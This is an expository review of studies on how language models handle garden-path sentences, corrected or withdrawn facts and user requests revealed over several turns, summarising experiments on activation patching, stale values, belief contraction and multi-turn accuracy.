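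The two strings contain the same words and differ only in the position of the comma. In the first the nurse washes the baby, and in the second the baby starts a new clause. $L$ is the logarithm of the odds between them. Comparing $L$ after the garden path with $L$ after its comma version, as the human study did, would mix the effect of the misreading with the effect of the comma. So Ding used all four primes:

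$$A=(L_{\text{hunted}}-L_{\text{slept}})-(L_{\text{hunted,}}-L_{\text{slept,}})$$

The punctuation is the same within each bracket, so a general tendency to copy it cancels out. The second bracket measures the verb's effect when a comma has prevented the misreading, and subtracting it removes that effect from the first. Suppose $L$ is 1.0 after "hunted", 0.2 after "slept", 0.3 after "hunted" with a comma and 0.2 after "slept" with a comma. Then $A$ is 0.8 minus 0.1, or 0.7. Ding calls this remainder the residue of the abandoned reading.

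In the first set of 93 garden-path sentences and their variants, the residue averaged 0.72 nats over 22 models. A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, so 0.72 nats multiplies the odds by $e^{0.72}$, or about two. If washing the baby and starting a new clause had been equally likely, this would raise the probability of washing the baby to about 67%. For comparison, Ding used "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", where the deer is the object. The garden path had 76% of the effect of that sentence, even though its ending had ruled out the object reading.

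Ding chose the formula for $A$ after seeing results from the first two models, which could have biased the choice toward a larger effect. This makes the later tests important. On 48 further sentences, which Ding used only after finalizing the analysis, the residue was positive in all 22 models but smaller, with a median of 0.36 nats. On the sentences from Christianson and colleagues, it was positive in all 24 models, with a median of 1.05 nats. The models also wrote more objects when they completed the fragments freely, with a controlled difference that averaged 5 percentage points and was positive in 11 of 12 models.

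The formula leaves two other explanations open. One is that a model might learn from the prime that this writer omits commas after verbs that can take an object, and apply that habit to the sentence about the nurse without having misread "the deer" as an object. Ding tested this with "While the man hunted they ran into the woods", since "they" can't be an object. If the habit were responsible, this prime would have as strong an effect as the garden path. But the garden path had the stronger effect in all 22 models, by 0.47 nats on average. About two thirds of the residue therefore depends on a noun that could be an object, and Ding attributes the rest to the object that the model expected after "hunted".

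The other possible explanation is that the words "hunted the deer" may produce the effect by themselves, whatever the rest of the sentence says. "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods" contains the same three words, but the deer can't be the object of "hunted". The median effect of this prime was only 12% of the garden path's. The share was much higher in some of the stronger models, at 45% in Llama-3.1-70B and over half in two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. In those models, a substantial part of the lingering effect may come from the three words rather than from a reading of the whole clause.

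All the sentences are in English, and most are of the same type as the one about the deer. For another type, such as "The student forgot the solution was in the back of the book", the residue was positive in 19 of 22 models but averaged only 0.03 nats. This result is hard to interpret because even a real object in a sentence of this type barely affected the test fragments. Ding needed exact probabilities and access to internal states, so the experiments don't include closed models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

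### Where the old reading sits

Up to "deer", the garden-path sentence is identical to the one in which the man really hunts the deer, so the model's states at "the deer" are identical too. Ding used activation patching in nine models to test whether later text draws on these states. At every layer, Ding replaced them with the states from the comma version, where the model has already read a comma that makes the deer a subject. The model then recomputed the rest of the prime. For the fragment about the nurse, Ding could let the model use the new states at either "the deer" or "ran into the woods", and the original states everywhere else.

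Replacing the states at "the deer" left 37% of the residue, pooled over the nine models. In the two largest, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, only 1% remained, with a margin of error that extends up to about 22%. Replacing the states at "ran into the woods" left the residue intact, with a pooled figure of 101%. The models differed considerably, and Qwen3-8B-Base kept 71% of the residue after the replacement at "the deer". But in every model, replacing the states at "the deer" removed more of the residue than replacing those at "ran into the woods".

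Any replacement disturbs a model somewhat, so Ding also replaced the states of "the deer" with states from a run where the same misleading words followed an extra opening sentence, "It was a quiet morning." This left between 70% and 111% of the residue. The states from the comma version therefore worked because they lacked the object reading, not merely because they came from another run. Replacing states only in the upper half of the network had no effect in two of the three models tested this way. Models must therefore pick up the old reading in the lower and middle layers when they process later text, which fits the finding by Lepori and colleagues that models take in context mostly in the lower half.

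A probe classified noun phrases as objects or subjects from their states with 96% to 99% accuracy. Shifting the states along the probe's direction removed much less of the residue than replacing them did. It removed more than random shifts in only three of seven models, so no single direction seems to encode the old reading.

The patching experiments show that the models go on using the old states after the correction, even though more recent states with the correct reading are available. (In a separate test, Ding found that plainly corrected facts also keep some influence, in most models by a different route.)

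### A trace of the correction

The corrected reading also leaves a trace, which has the opposite effect. Ding gave the models a second garden path, "While the nurse washed the baby cried", and recorded the surprisal of "cried", which should be higher if a model parses "the baby" as the object of "washed". If only the old reading had an effect, the sentence about the deer should raise this surprisal, but the same four-way contrast averaged only 0.05 nats. It was clearly positive in five of the 22 models and clearly negative in four.

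Ding's explanation is that the models also adapt, so reading a sentence in which a noun after such a verb turns out to start a new clause makes them more likely to predict the same structure again. Psychologists have proposed both processes as rival explanations of priming in people. One is that a structure stays active after use, and the other is that people adjust their expectations in proportion to their error.

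If the pull of the old reading and the adaptation both affect the models, they should depend on different things. The pull should be stronger the more the model expected an object after "hunted", and it was in all 22 models. The adaptation should be stronger the more surprising "ran" was. In 21 of the 22 models, the contrast at "cried" was lower when "ran" was more surprising, which is consistent with more adaptation.

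Sentences differ in many ways, so Ding also kept the opening fixed and varied only what came after "the deer". Each model then built the same first reading every time, and only the correction varied in how surprising it was. The three models that had adapted in the first analysis adapted more when the correction was more surprising. Two models that had not adapted in the first analysis did not adapt here either. Adaptation is therefore common in these models but not universal.

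Patching showed that the two traces are in different places. In all nine models, replacing the states at "the deer" lowered the contrast at "cried", while replacing those at "ran into the woods" raised it. This would also explain an odd result in the two largest models, where replacing the states of the main clause nearly doubled the residue, because doing so would have removed the correction's trace, which was holding back the old reading. Ding links the two sets of states to the competing representations that Slattery and colleagues propose for people, although no one has shown that human memory separates them this way.

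The adaptation also makes it hard to compare models with people directly. After a garden path, up to 29% of a model's completions were garden-path sentences without a comma, compared with at most 2.4% after the comma version. None of these completions count as giving the verb an object, so the simple comparison from the human study was reversed in most of the Llama and Qwen models. In Llama-3.1-70B, garden paths lowered the share of completions with an object by 17.6 percentage points. Among the other completions, garden paths raised that share in all 12 models. People in the original study spoke their completions, so they could not omit a comma.

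### Why asking the model is a different test

Asking a model whether the man hunted the deer is not a reliable way to measure the residue. Ding's models answered yes much more often after the garden path than after the comma version, and more often still when the ambiguous stretch was longer, as people do. But in the ten models that could answer simple control questions, sentences that drew more wrong answers did not tend to leave more residue (the correlations were between −0.30 and 0.15). Both measures were consistent when Ding split the data in half and compared the halves, so noise is an unlikely explanation.

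The two tests therefore measure different things. A model can correctly deny that the man hunted the deer and still be more inclined, a sentence later, to favor a sentence in which the nurse washes the baby. A wrong "yes" may also be a guess about hunting that has little to do with the misreading. The residue shows up only as a preference for one sentence structure over another, so it isn't evidence that the model believes anything false about the deer.

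Hanna and Mueller had found a similar separation inside Gemma-2-2b. The model answered 71% of questions correctly for sentences like the one about the politician, and 83% for another type. The components behind its answers were almost entirely different from those that tracked the two readings, with an overlap of 0.2% for the first type and none for the second. The most influential ones simply made "Yes" or "No" more likely, and some of these responded to phrases like "Of course". Hanna and Mueller found no sign that the model repaired its earlier analysis or built a new grammatical analysis to answer the question, but they may have missed something, because their method finds only some of the relevant components. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, report that the standard technique for extracting such components has particular trouble with garden-path sentences, because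 it treats what a model represents at each token as independent of what came before.

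## When a fact is updated or withdrawn, does the model use what now holds?

A misreading keeps some influence on what a model writes even after the sentence has corrected it, and the same could be true of facts. Suppose a user has told a model that a meeting is on Thursday. A later message can bear on this in three ways:

- It can replace the value: "The meeting has moved to Monday." Thursday was right until then.
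- It can correct a false statement: "Sorry, I misread the invitation. The meeting is on Monday." Thursday was never right.
- It can withdraw a reason without denying the conclusion: "Ignore what Tom told us about the meeting." If Tom was the only source, the model no longer knows the day. If the invitation also gives Thursday, the answer should stay as it was.

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, connect the last case to Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson's 1985 theory of belief change. In that theory, revision means accepting a new statement and giving up whatever contradicts it, while contraction means giving up a belief without accepting its opposite. Replacing or correcting a value calls for revision, and withdrawing a reason calls for contraction. Contracting correctly requires knowing which conclusions depended on the lost belief and whether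 anything else supports them. Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, solved this by storing the reasons for each belief. A language model has no such record, only the text so far and the states it computed while processing that text.

### Replacing a value

An old-value error, which researchers call stale binding, is an answer that gives a superseded value of the right variable. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for these errors called Controlled In-Context Memory (CICM). It consists of dialogues and logs whose current state a program can compute, so wrong answers can be sorted into old values, values of other variables and everything else.

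In a simpler test, the researchers assigned one number after another to the same variable, with unrelated lines in between. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, was almost always right when the variable had only one value. Its accuracy fell as old values accumulated, even when the prompts were the same length. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable.

In *Diagnosing Retrieval Bias Under Multiple In-Context Knowledge Updates in Large Language Models*, Qiao, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models for the first and latest values in a list of 32 to 512 updates. As the list grew, models stayed accurate on the first value but became less accurate on the latest. The gap also appeared for real facts, such as who is president of Italy, with an average of fewer than nine updates. Telling models to rehearse each update or to treat earlier values as obsolete helped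 only a little.

Newer models have largely stopped giving outdated values. In a test by Guo and colleagues with 256 old identifiers for the same item, GPT-4o gave an old one in 32 of 36 dialogues, even when it could write a sentence of reasoning first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 correctly, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gave an old identifier twice.

Strong models failed only after the researchers made the updates depend on one another. The hardest logs list 2,048 operations on 16 slots in a warehouse or a software build system. Each operation moves the contents of two, three or four slots around in a cycle, and it counts only if the log marks it as committed and as part of production. The model must then name the item in one slot. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 such questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when given a list of the final contents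 instead of the log. Of Opus's 22 failures, 13 named an item that had been in the slot earlier, and 9 reached the limit of 128,000 output tokens before answering.

These failures are probably slips in a long calculation rather than old-value errors. In one of them, Opus traced the item backwards through 210 moves without a mistake, then misread a single cycle and followed the wrong item from there. The wrong answers were old occupants of the slot, but that is weak evidence of old-value errors. At the rate of movement in that log, the contents of a slot change more than 200 times, and there are only 16 items, so almost any wrong item would have been there at some point.

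A variant of the logs comes closer to reinterpretation, because a later line can change what an earlier one did. Some operations are pending when the log lists them and take effect if a later line confirms them. Opus 4.8 answered 12 of 17 questions about these logs correctly, compared with 16 of 17 when the same operations appeared at the point where they took effect. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few logs it could easily be due to chance.

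*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports similar results for four more recent models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Its benchmark, StateBench, produces easy and hard versions of the same problem, with the same number of assignments in the same places. Where the hard version swaps two variables, an easier one writes in the resulting value directly. All four models did well when each update stated the new value outright, but they fell to chance on swaps and on updates like "x = x + 5" once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

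When every update states the variable's value, the model only needs to find the last one. When the updates build on one another, a change at almost any step can alter the answer, so the model has to work through the steps. Current models can therefore find the latest of many stated values, but they still have trouble computing a current value that no line states.

### How an old value wins

Researchers can look inside the smaller open models that do make old-value errors. Guo and colleagues used dialogues in which a user changes preferences about meals, music or ways of learning. They trained a probe to read the current preference from the model's last layer at the position where the model produces its answer. When the model named an old preference, the probe still gave the current one a mean probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. There were 21 candidate preferences,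 and probes trained on shuffled labels gave the current one between 3.2% and 6.4%. The current preference was therefore still available in the state that produced the wrong answer.

The researchers explain the errors with a simplified transformer that has one layer and copies each value with a probability equal to its attention weight. If $s_c$ is the attention score of the current value and $s_1$ to $s_k$ are the scores of $k$ old values, then

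$$\frac{P(\text{current value})}{P(\text{any old value})}=\frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_1}+\dots+e^{s_k}}$$

Suppose the current value has a score of 1 and each old value has a score of 0. With one old value, the current value gets 73% of the weight. With eight, it gets 25%, although its score hasn't changed.

This can't be the whole explanation. In the example, each old value gets only about 9%, so a model that always writes its most probable token would still give the current one. For it to give an old value, something has to favour that value in particular. A recent mention can do this, even if it says the value is obsolete. In one test, the user remarks that a certain preference "was an earlier choice" and "is no longer current". Qwen2.5-7B gave old values in 14.8% of its answers when this remark came 20–32 messages before the question, and in 36.7% when it came 2–8 messages before. GPT-4o gave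 no old values in either case.

Two interventions support the idea that attention is responsible. In the first, the researchers took 120 prompts on which Qwen2.5-7B had failed and made versions that it answered correctly, in which the earlier values belonged to other variables. Copying the attention keys of the old values from the successful runs into the failed ones closed 49% of the gap in how strongly the model favoured the current value. Copying the keys of the current value made things worse. This suggests that at least part of the failure comes from the old values matching the question too well, rather than from the current value matching it too weakly.

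The second intervention redirected attention while the model answered. In selected heads, the researchers added a number β to the attention scores of the current value and subtracted it from those of the old values. In the example with eight old values, β = 1 raises the current value's share from 25% to about 72%. Adjusting β for each input corrected between 84% and 95% of old-value errors in five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the models kept at least 98% of their originally correct answers. A fixed β corrected far fewer errors, 208 of 487 in Qwen2.5-7B and 13 of 491 in Qwen2.5-14B.

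This repair has limited use because a separate program must first identify the current value. One could instead add that value to the prompt, which worked better than the repair in the Qwen and Mistral models but worse in Llama and Gemma. The repair's success shows that the model could have given the right answer from the states it already had. It doesn't prove that misdirected attention caused the errors, since pushing a model's attention towards the right answer might help whatever the cause.

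A further test in Pythia-160M, a very small model, shows why it is hard to fix an update permanently. Replacing the updated value's key with one from a successful run corrected 92.8% of failures when the question came immediately after the update. The same replacement corrected 8.7% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came before the question.

In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) found a similar persistence in eight open models, using dialogues about tasks such as booking a restaurant. They compared pairs of dialogues that differed only in whether the user's last message kept or replaced an earlier value. Blocking the model's attention to the place where the user first stated that value reduced its relative preference for the value by an average of 14.66 log-probability units if the value was still current and 6.31 if the user had replaced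 it. The models therefore took account of the change, but the old mention kept much of its influence. Right after an update, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four depended about equally on both, and the other four more on the old one.

One of Dokme and Heck's results seems to conflict with the probe results from Guo and colleagues. Just before the model wrote its search query, a probe could hardly tell which of two values was current. Its accuracy was 51% to 59%, where guessing would give 50%. The difference may come from when the probe reads the model's state. Guo and colleagues probed after a question had named the variable, and Dokme and Heck could also read values far better once the text had named the detail to fill in, such as the price range. This suggests that the models look up a value when they need it, with the old and new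 mentions both still in the context, rather than keeping an updated list of facts.

Dokme and Heck summarise this as "append, select, deploy": new information joins the old, the model has to select what applies, and the selected value has to reach the output. Larger models select better. When a model had to choose the valid value in both dialogues of a pair, accuracy ranged from 2.7% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 72.1% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

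### Correcting a false statement

Ding tested corrections with 200 short contexts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." Each model then continued the sentence "To confirm, the meeting is on", and Ding compared the probabilities of the two days. Any mention of Thursday might make the word more likely, so Ding also used a control context that put a dinner, rather than the meeting, on Thursday.

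Compared with the control, the corrected statement shifted the odds towards Thursday in eight of nine open models, by 0.6 to 2.3 nats, or a factor of about 1.8 to 10. In those eight models, a false statement about the meeting had more influence after its correction than a statement about something else. Such a shift can occur without an old-value error. If the odds of Thursday against Monday were 1 to 50 in the control, a shift of 2.3 nats would make them about 1 to 5, and Monday would still be by far the likelier answer. In the ninth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the odds shifted away from Thursday.

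Ding then blocked attention between different parts of the text to find out how the old value reached the answer. In six of the models, the pull remained when only the answer was kept from attending to the false statement, but disappeared when all later tokens were. These models must therefore pass "Thursday" along through the tokens that come after it, including those of the correction itself. In Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, blocking only the answer's attention to the false statement cut the pull by about half or removed it, so these models mostly read the statement directly.

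To test whether the pull weakens when the statement is marked as false in advance, Ding took the statement's states from a version with the word "Mistake:" before it and put them into the run with the later correction. At least 72% of the pull remained in all eight models that showed one, so it seems to depend on the value itself, whether or not the statement was marked as false beforehand. In the garden-path sentences, by contrast, replacing the states of the misread noun removed most of the effect, because the influence came from how the model had read the noun.

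The contexts all come from ten simple templates, and Ding could test only open models. But the results give a reason to delete a false statement where possible instead of adding a correction below it.

A model that adopts a correction has not necessarily judged it to be right. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) describes experiments in which a model often repeated an outdated fact even though the correction was in the same context. The model was much more likely to use the new value when the update's wording named the question it bore on, and it adopted such updates nearly as readily when the new value was false. That result comes from a single configuration, but it suggests that models can adopt an update because of how it is worded, largely regardless of whether it is true.

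### Withdrawing a reason

With a withdrawn reason, it is easier to tell whether a model has gone back to the evidence, because sometimes the right response is to change nothing. Park and colleagues built a simple selection task for this. The model has to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. One example looks like this:

| Candidate | Score | Priority |
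|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | no |
| B | 9 | yes |
| C | 5 | no |

The model chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement "B has priority" and repeats the question. B is still the right choice, but now because of its score. In a second version, A has 9 points and B has 7, so the answer should change to A after the withdrawal.

Ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters answered the initial question almost perfectly. After a fact was withdrawn, their average accuracy was 93.1% when the answer should change, but only 46.7% when it should stay the same.

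The 93.1% isn't enough to show successful revision, because a much cruder rule would score even higher. A model that drops B as soon as B loses priority, and then picks the better of A and C, gets every case right when the answer should change and every case wrong when it should stay. OLMo-2-7B came close to this pattern, with 87.5% on answers that should change and 0.4% on answers that should stay. Qwen3-32B scored 100% and 97.8%, so it must have taken B's score into account. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Qwen3-14B kept the right answer in 17.1% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 91.1%.

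The high average for changed answers therefore suggests that models react to a withdrawal. Only good results on both kinds of case would show that they reassess the evidence, and most of these models did not do well on both.

Park and colleagues then let the models write a short reason before answering. They also adapted three existing datasets. In bAbI, the model has to say where a person is from reports of their movements. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, it has to say whether a statement is true, false or unknown given certain premises. The table gives the average accuracy after the withdrawal, in percent:

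| Task | Should stay, direct answer | Should change, direct answer | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

The two logic tasks are harder to interpret because the models answered only 63.1% and 52.7% of the initial questions correctly. Still, the pattern in FOLIO resembles the one in the priority task. When the right answer in FOLIO changes, it changes from "true" or "false" to "unknown", so a model that says "unknown" after every withdrawal would get all of those cases right.

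The difference is reversed in bAbI. If the reports say that Mary went to the kitchen and then to the garden, and the user withdraws the report about the garden, the right answer is the kitchen. The model has to return to a value that a later report had replaced, and models often failed to do this without written reasoning. A general tendency to drop whatever the user has withdrawn therefore doesn't explain all the results.

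Written reasoning helped most on cases where the answer should stay the same, with large gains for some models. In the priority task, Qwen3-14B rose from 17.1% to 97.5% on those cases, but OLMo-2-7B reached only 13.4%.

The reasons that accompanied wrong answers suggest what went wrong. In one priority case, candidate S had 837 points and X had 774. After the withdrawal of S's priority, two Gemma models correctly stated that the highest score now decided, and then chose X as the candidate with "the highest score at 774". They had treated the loss of priority as if it removed S from the contest. Llama-3.1-8B repeated the rule and chose X without comparing any scores. So a model can write out the right rule for reassessing the evidence and still fail to apply it. (These texts are the models' own accounts, which may not reflect how they arrived at the answers.)

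On ProofWriter, two Qwen models also made a different mistake. After a withdrawal had removed all support for a statement, they noted that nothing supported it any more but then answered "false" instead of "unknown". In belief-revision terms, they should have just dropped the old belief (contraction), but they accepted its negation.

Asking the models to reconsider helped little. The researchers told them, for example, to exclude the withdrawn evidence and keep the previous answer if the remaining evidence still supported it. In five models answering directly, such instructions raised accuracy on cases where the answer should stay the same by an average of 3.2 percentage points over the four tasks, compared with 1.4 points for general advice to answer carefully. In the priority task, the specific instructions raised it by 8.6 points and the general advice by 7.0, so much of the gain there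 may have come from extra care rather than the specific request.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) had a much larger effect. It raised accuracy on answers that should stay by an average of 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task, and brought all five models to at least 98.8% in the priority task. But training on the priority task improved accuracy on the other three tasks by only 2.0 to 6.0 points, and Llama-3.1-8B got worse at two of them. If the models had learned a general method of checking what still supports a conclusion, more of the gain would probably have carried over. They may instead have learned that in the priority task the highest score decides the answer after a withdrawal.

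These results come from fairly small models, and larger ones may well do better. Guo and colleagues included withdrawals in planning tasks for GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5. The models had to book venues or schedule sessions under requirements that changed over 24 or 96 instructions. A withdrawal cancelled one earlier instruction and left the others in force. Each model found the best plan in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The remaining cases were unusable outputs, such as answers that were cut off or in the wrong format, rather than wrong decisions. The prompts explained how withdrawals work, and the scores combine withdrawals with ordinary updates. The results are good evidence that strong reasoning models can apply explicit rules for withdrawal, but they don't separately measure the case where a conclusion loses one reason and keeps another.

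## Do models revise an early guess about what the user wants?

A user can change what an earlier message calls for by adding to it. For example, a user might ask for a cheap hotel in Lisbon, get three suggestions near the airport, and then mention that she is coming for a conference at the university. Her first message now calls for a cheap hotel near the university, even though she hasn't corrected or withdrawn anything. The airport hotels were a reasonable guess, but they no longer suit her.

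Requests often develop like this. Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, examined the user messages in 670 commercial conversations and in 7,463 from PRISM, a public research collection. All were in English and had at least two user messages. In 30.1% of the commercial conversations and 48.7% of the PRISM ones, no single message contained most of the distinct content words that the user wrote. That is partly just because each message is short compared with the whole conversation. Tannenbaum also used keyword rules to detect nine kinds of content, such as a budget, a location or a correction. In 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of the PRISM ones, at least one kind appeared earlier but not in the last message. (Tannenbaum works at Aiso, an AI-search company, which may have a commercial interest in the result.)

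### The same task, whole and in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle instructions revealed over several turns. The researchers split each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get to 60. The first piece asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other pieces supply the numbers and mention that he is fighting his sister. GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing the next piece after each reply and rewording it to fit the conversation. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, so a wrong early attempt did not itself count against the model.

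The six tasks were writing Python functions, database queries and calls to software tools, solving maths problems, describing tables, and summarising documents. The researchers ran 15 models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times on each instruction. On average, the models scored 39% lower when they received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it whole in one message. (A figure caption in the paper gives 35%, but the individual models' results average 39%.) When the researchers sent all the pieces together as a bulleted list, the models kept 95% of their score, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

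In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two pieces lowered performance. The same models showed no drop on a translation task where each message added two more sentences to translate, so the earlier work stayed valid and the model only had to extend it. Laban and colleagues suspect that models do worse when a new detail changes the whole answer.

They also asked whether the models had lost the ability to do the tasks or had become less reliable. For the ten scores $S$ on one instruction, they defined

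$$A=\text{percentile}_{90}(S)\qquad U=\text{percentile}_{90}(S)-\text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Ability, measured by the score on a good run, fell by 16% on average. Unreliability, measured by the gap between the scores on a good run and a bad one, rose by 112%. The researchers conclude that the models mostly became less reliable.

However, these measures are coarse for the four tasks that a model can only pass or fail. A model that solves a problem in three runs out of ten gets 100 for both ability and unreliability, the same as a model that solves it in seven. The split therefore shows that models can often still solve the problem on a good run, but not how rare good runs have become.

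Even with the randomness setting at zero for both GPT-4o and the simulated user, unreliability was still about 30 points when the instruction came in pieces, compared with 2.8 when it came whole. A tiny difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### What newer models lose

All of those models are now old. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, ran a related test on newer ones. Their simulated user could add a detail, change a detail, or switch to a related question that reuses some of the earlier details. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.5 got right:

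| | Maths | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Two details added later | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Two details changed | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Two switches of question | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All six of these steps | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

The row for added details is closest to the 2025 experiment. GPT-5.5 lost 3 to 6 points there, except in web research, where it lost 19. Each benchmark had only 50 to 200 problems, so the small differences could be due to chance.

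This test is milder than the original, which gave every detail separately. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the original test's four pass-or-fail tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged 91.1% with whole instructions and 48.5% with pieces, which is no better than the models of 2025. The two studies differ in both the model and the number of pieces, so we can't tell how much of the contrast is due to progress. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) also reports a loss on a task outside the original test, answering questions that require combining several facts, whether or not the model can search documents for them.

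In maths and database queries, switching to another question lowered accuracy more than adding or changing details did. After a switch, the earlier details are still true, but the model has to work out which of them matter for the new question. Tack and colleagues had GPT-5.1 state what the user currently wanted after each turn of the maths conversations. It was right 98% of the time with two added details, 96% with two changed details and 82% with two switches. Its final answers were correct 97.0%, 96.5% and 87.0% of the time, respectively. This suggests that its errors after a switch often came from answering the wrong question rather than from miscalculating.

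### Is the early guess a mistake?

Laban and colleagues think that models answer too soon, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely too heavily on their first answer. Later answers tended to be bloated, as if the models had patched their earlier answer instead of starting again. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. They wrote replies that were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

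On this account, the model's guess acts much like the outdated facts in the previous section, except that the model wrote it and nobody has said it is wrong.

Liu and colleagues dispute that the guess is a mistake at all. Developers train models to be helpful, and most users would rather have a provisional answer than a list of questions. In their view, the trouble starts when the simulated user ignores a wrong guess and simply supplies the next detail, because models tend to treat a user who carries on as a satisfied one. They split the model's task into two steps:

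$$P(R\mid C)=\sum_I P(R\mid I)\,P(I\mid C)$$

Let $C$ be the conversation, $I$ something the user might want, and $R$ the model's reply. $P(I\mid C)$ describes how the model infers what the user wants, and $P(R\mid I)$ describes how it carries out a known request. Suppose a model carries out a clear request correctly 95% of the time but identifies the right request only 55% of the time. If it never succeeds after misidentifying the request, it will be right in about 52% of conversations, even though it is no worse at carrying out clear requests.

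To improve the first step, Liu and colleagues added a mediator, a model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request, which the tested model then answers. The mediator followed general rules that another model had derived from five example problems per task. It raised the average score from 53.6% to 73.9% for GPT-4o-mini, from 48.5% to 72.6% for GPT-5.2, and from 60.8% to 81.9% for DeepSeek V3.2, recovering roughly three fifths of what each model had lost. An ordinary summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 54.7%.

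The rewriting shows that the models can still do the tasks, but it doesn't show that the user was unclear. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models and better training can't close the gap because the conversation lacks the necessary information. But the mediator knew nothing about the particular request beyond what the conversation contained, so most of the information must have been there. It was also told to collect details only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies. The tested model therefore received a clearer request without its own earlier guesses, and either change could explain the gain.

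Training can also help. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B to wait until the user has given all the details, then answer as it would if they had come in a single message. Its accuracy on the test that splits the request into pieces rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. But the trained model avoids making an early guess, so the gain doesn't show that it got better at revising one.

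Two tests could separate the two explanations. In the first, the simulated user says "no, that's not what I meant" after a wrong guess. If the user's silence is the problem, most of the loss should disappear. In the second, the user restates the entire request at the end of the conversation, which removes any doubt about what the user wants but leaves the model's earlier replies in the context.

Laban and colleagues tried the restatement on the four pass-or-fail tasks. GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the instruction came in pieces, 76.6% when a final message repeated all the pieces, and 90.9% when it got the same list in a fresh conversation. The restatement closed 17.5 points of a 31.8-point gap, though some of that may come from the extra attempt. The last message contained everything, so the other 14.3 points can't be due to an unclear or incomplete request and must come from something in the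 earlier conversation. GPT-4o-mini showed much the same pattern, with 50.4%, 66.5% and 84.4%. Each explanation seems to account for a large part of the loss in these two models.

Newer models may recover more of the lost accuracy once the request is clear. When Tack and colleagues restated the current request for GPT-5.5 at every turn, its accuracy on database queries with two switches rose from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for a single message. The test had 100 questions, so the remaining gap is only five answers.

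### Taking out the model's own replies

Changing only the model's side of the conversation tests more directly whether it relies on its earlier answers. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) kept the user's messages in the maths test but replaced the model's earlier replies with a placeholder, which recovered part of the lost accuracy. In some of the recovered cases, the model had originally invented a detail early on and carried it through to a wrong answer.

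In the same study's test on real chats, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged that 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 had wrongly carried over something from an earlier reply. In the most common type (39 cases), the model continued along the lines of an earlier answer even though the user had asked for something else. In a related example, a user who had received code for one method of analysis wrote "use t-SNE instead", and the model's new code kept a setting that belonged to the old method.

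Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated the flagged replies again. The judge found no carry-over in any of the 96 cases tested. This makes it unlikely that the length of the context caused the errors. But the test partly guarantees this result, because a model can't carry over content that has been removed.

Removing the model's earlier replies makes less difference when successful conversations are included as well as failures. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2025 experiment with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replayed the user's messages from 2,973 conversations, replacing every earlier reply with "Acknowledged". The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. A small average change can result from larger gains and losses that offset each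 other, since an earlier reply may contain useful work as well as a wrong guess. Some of the user's messages also respond to the model's replies and make less sense without them.

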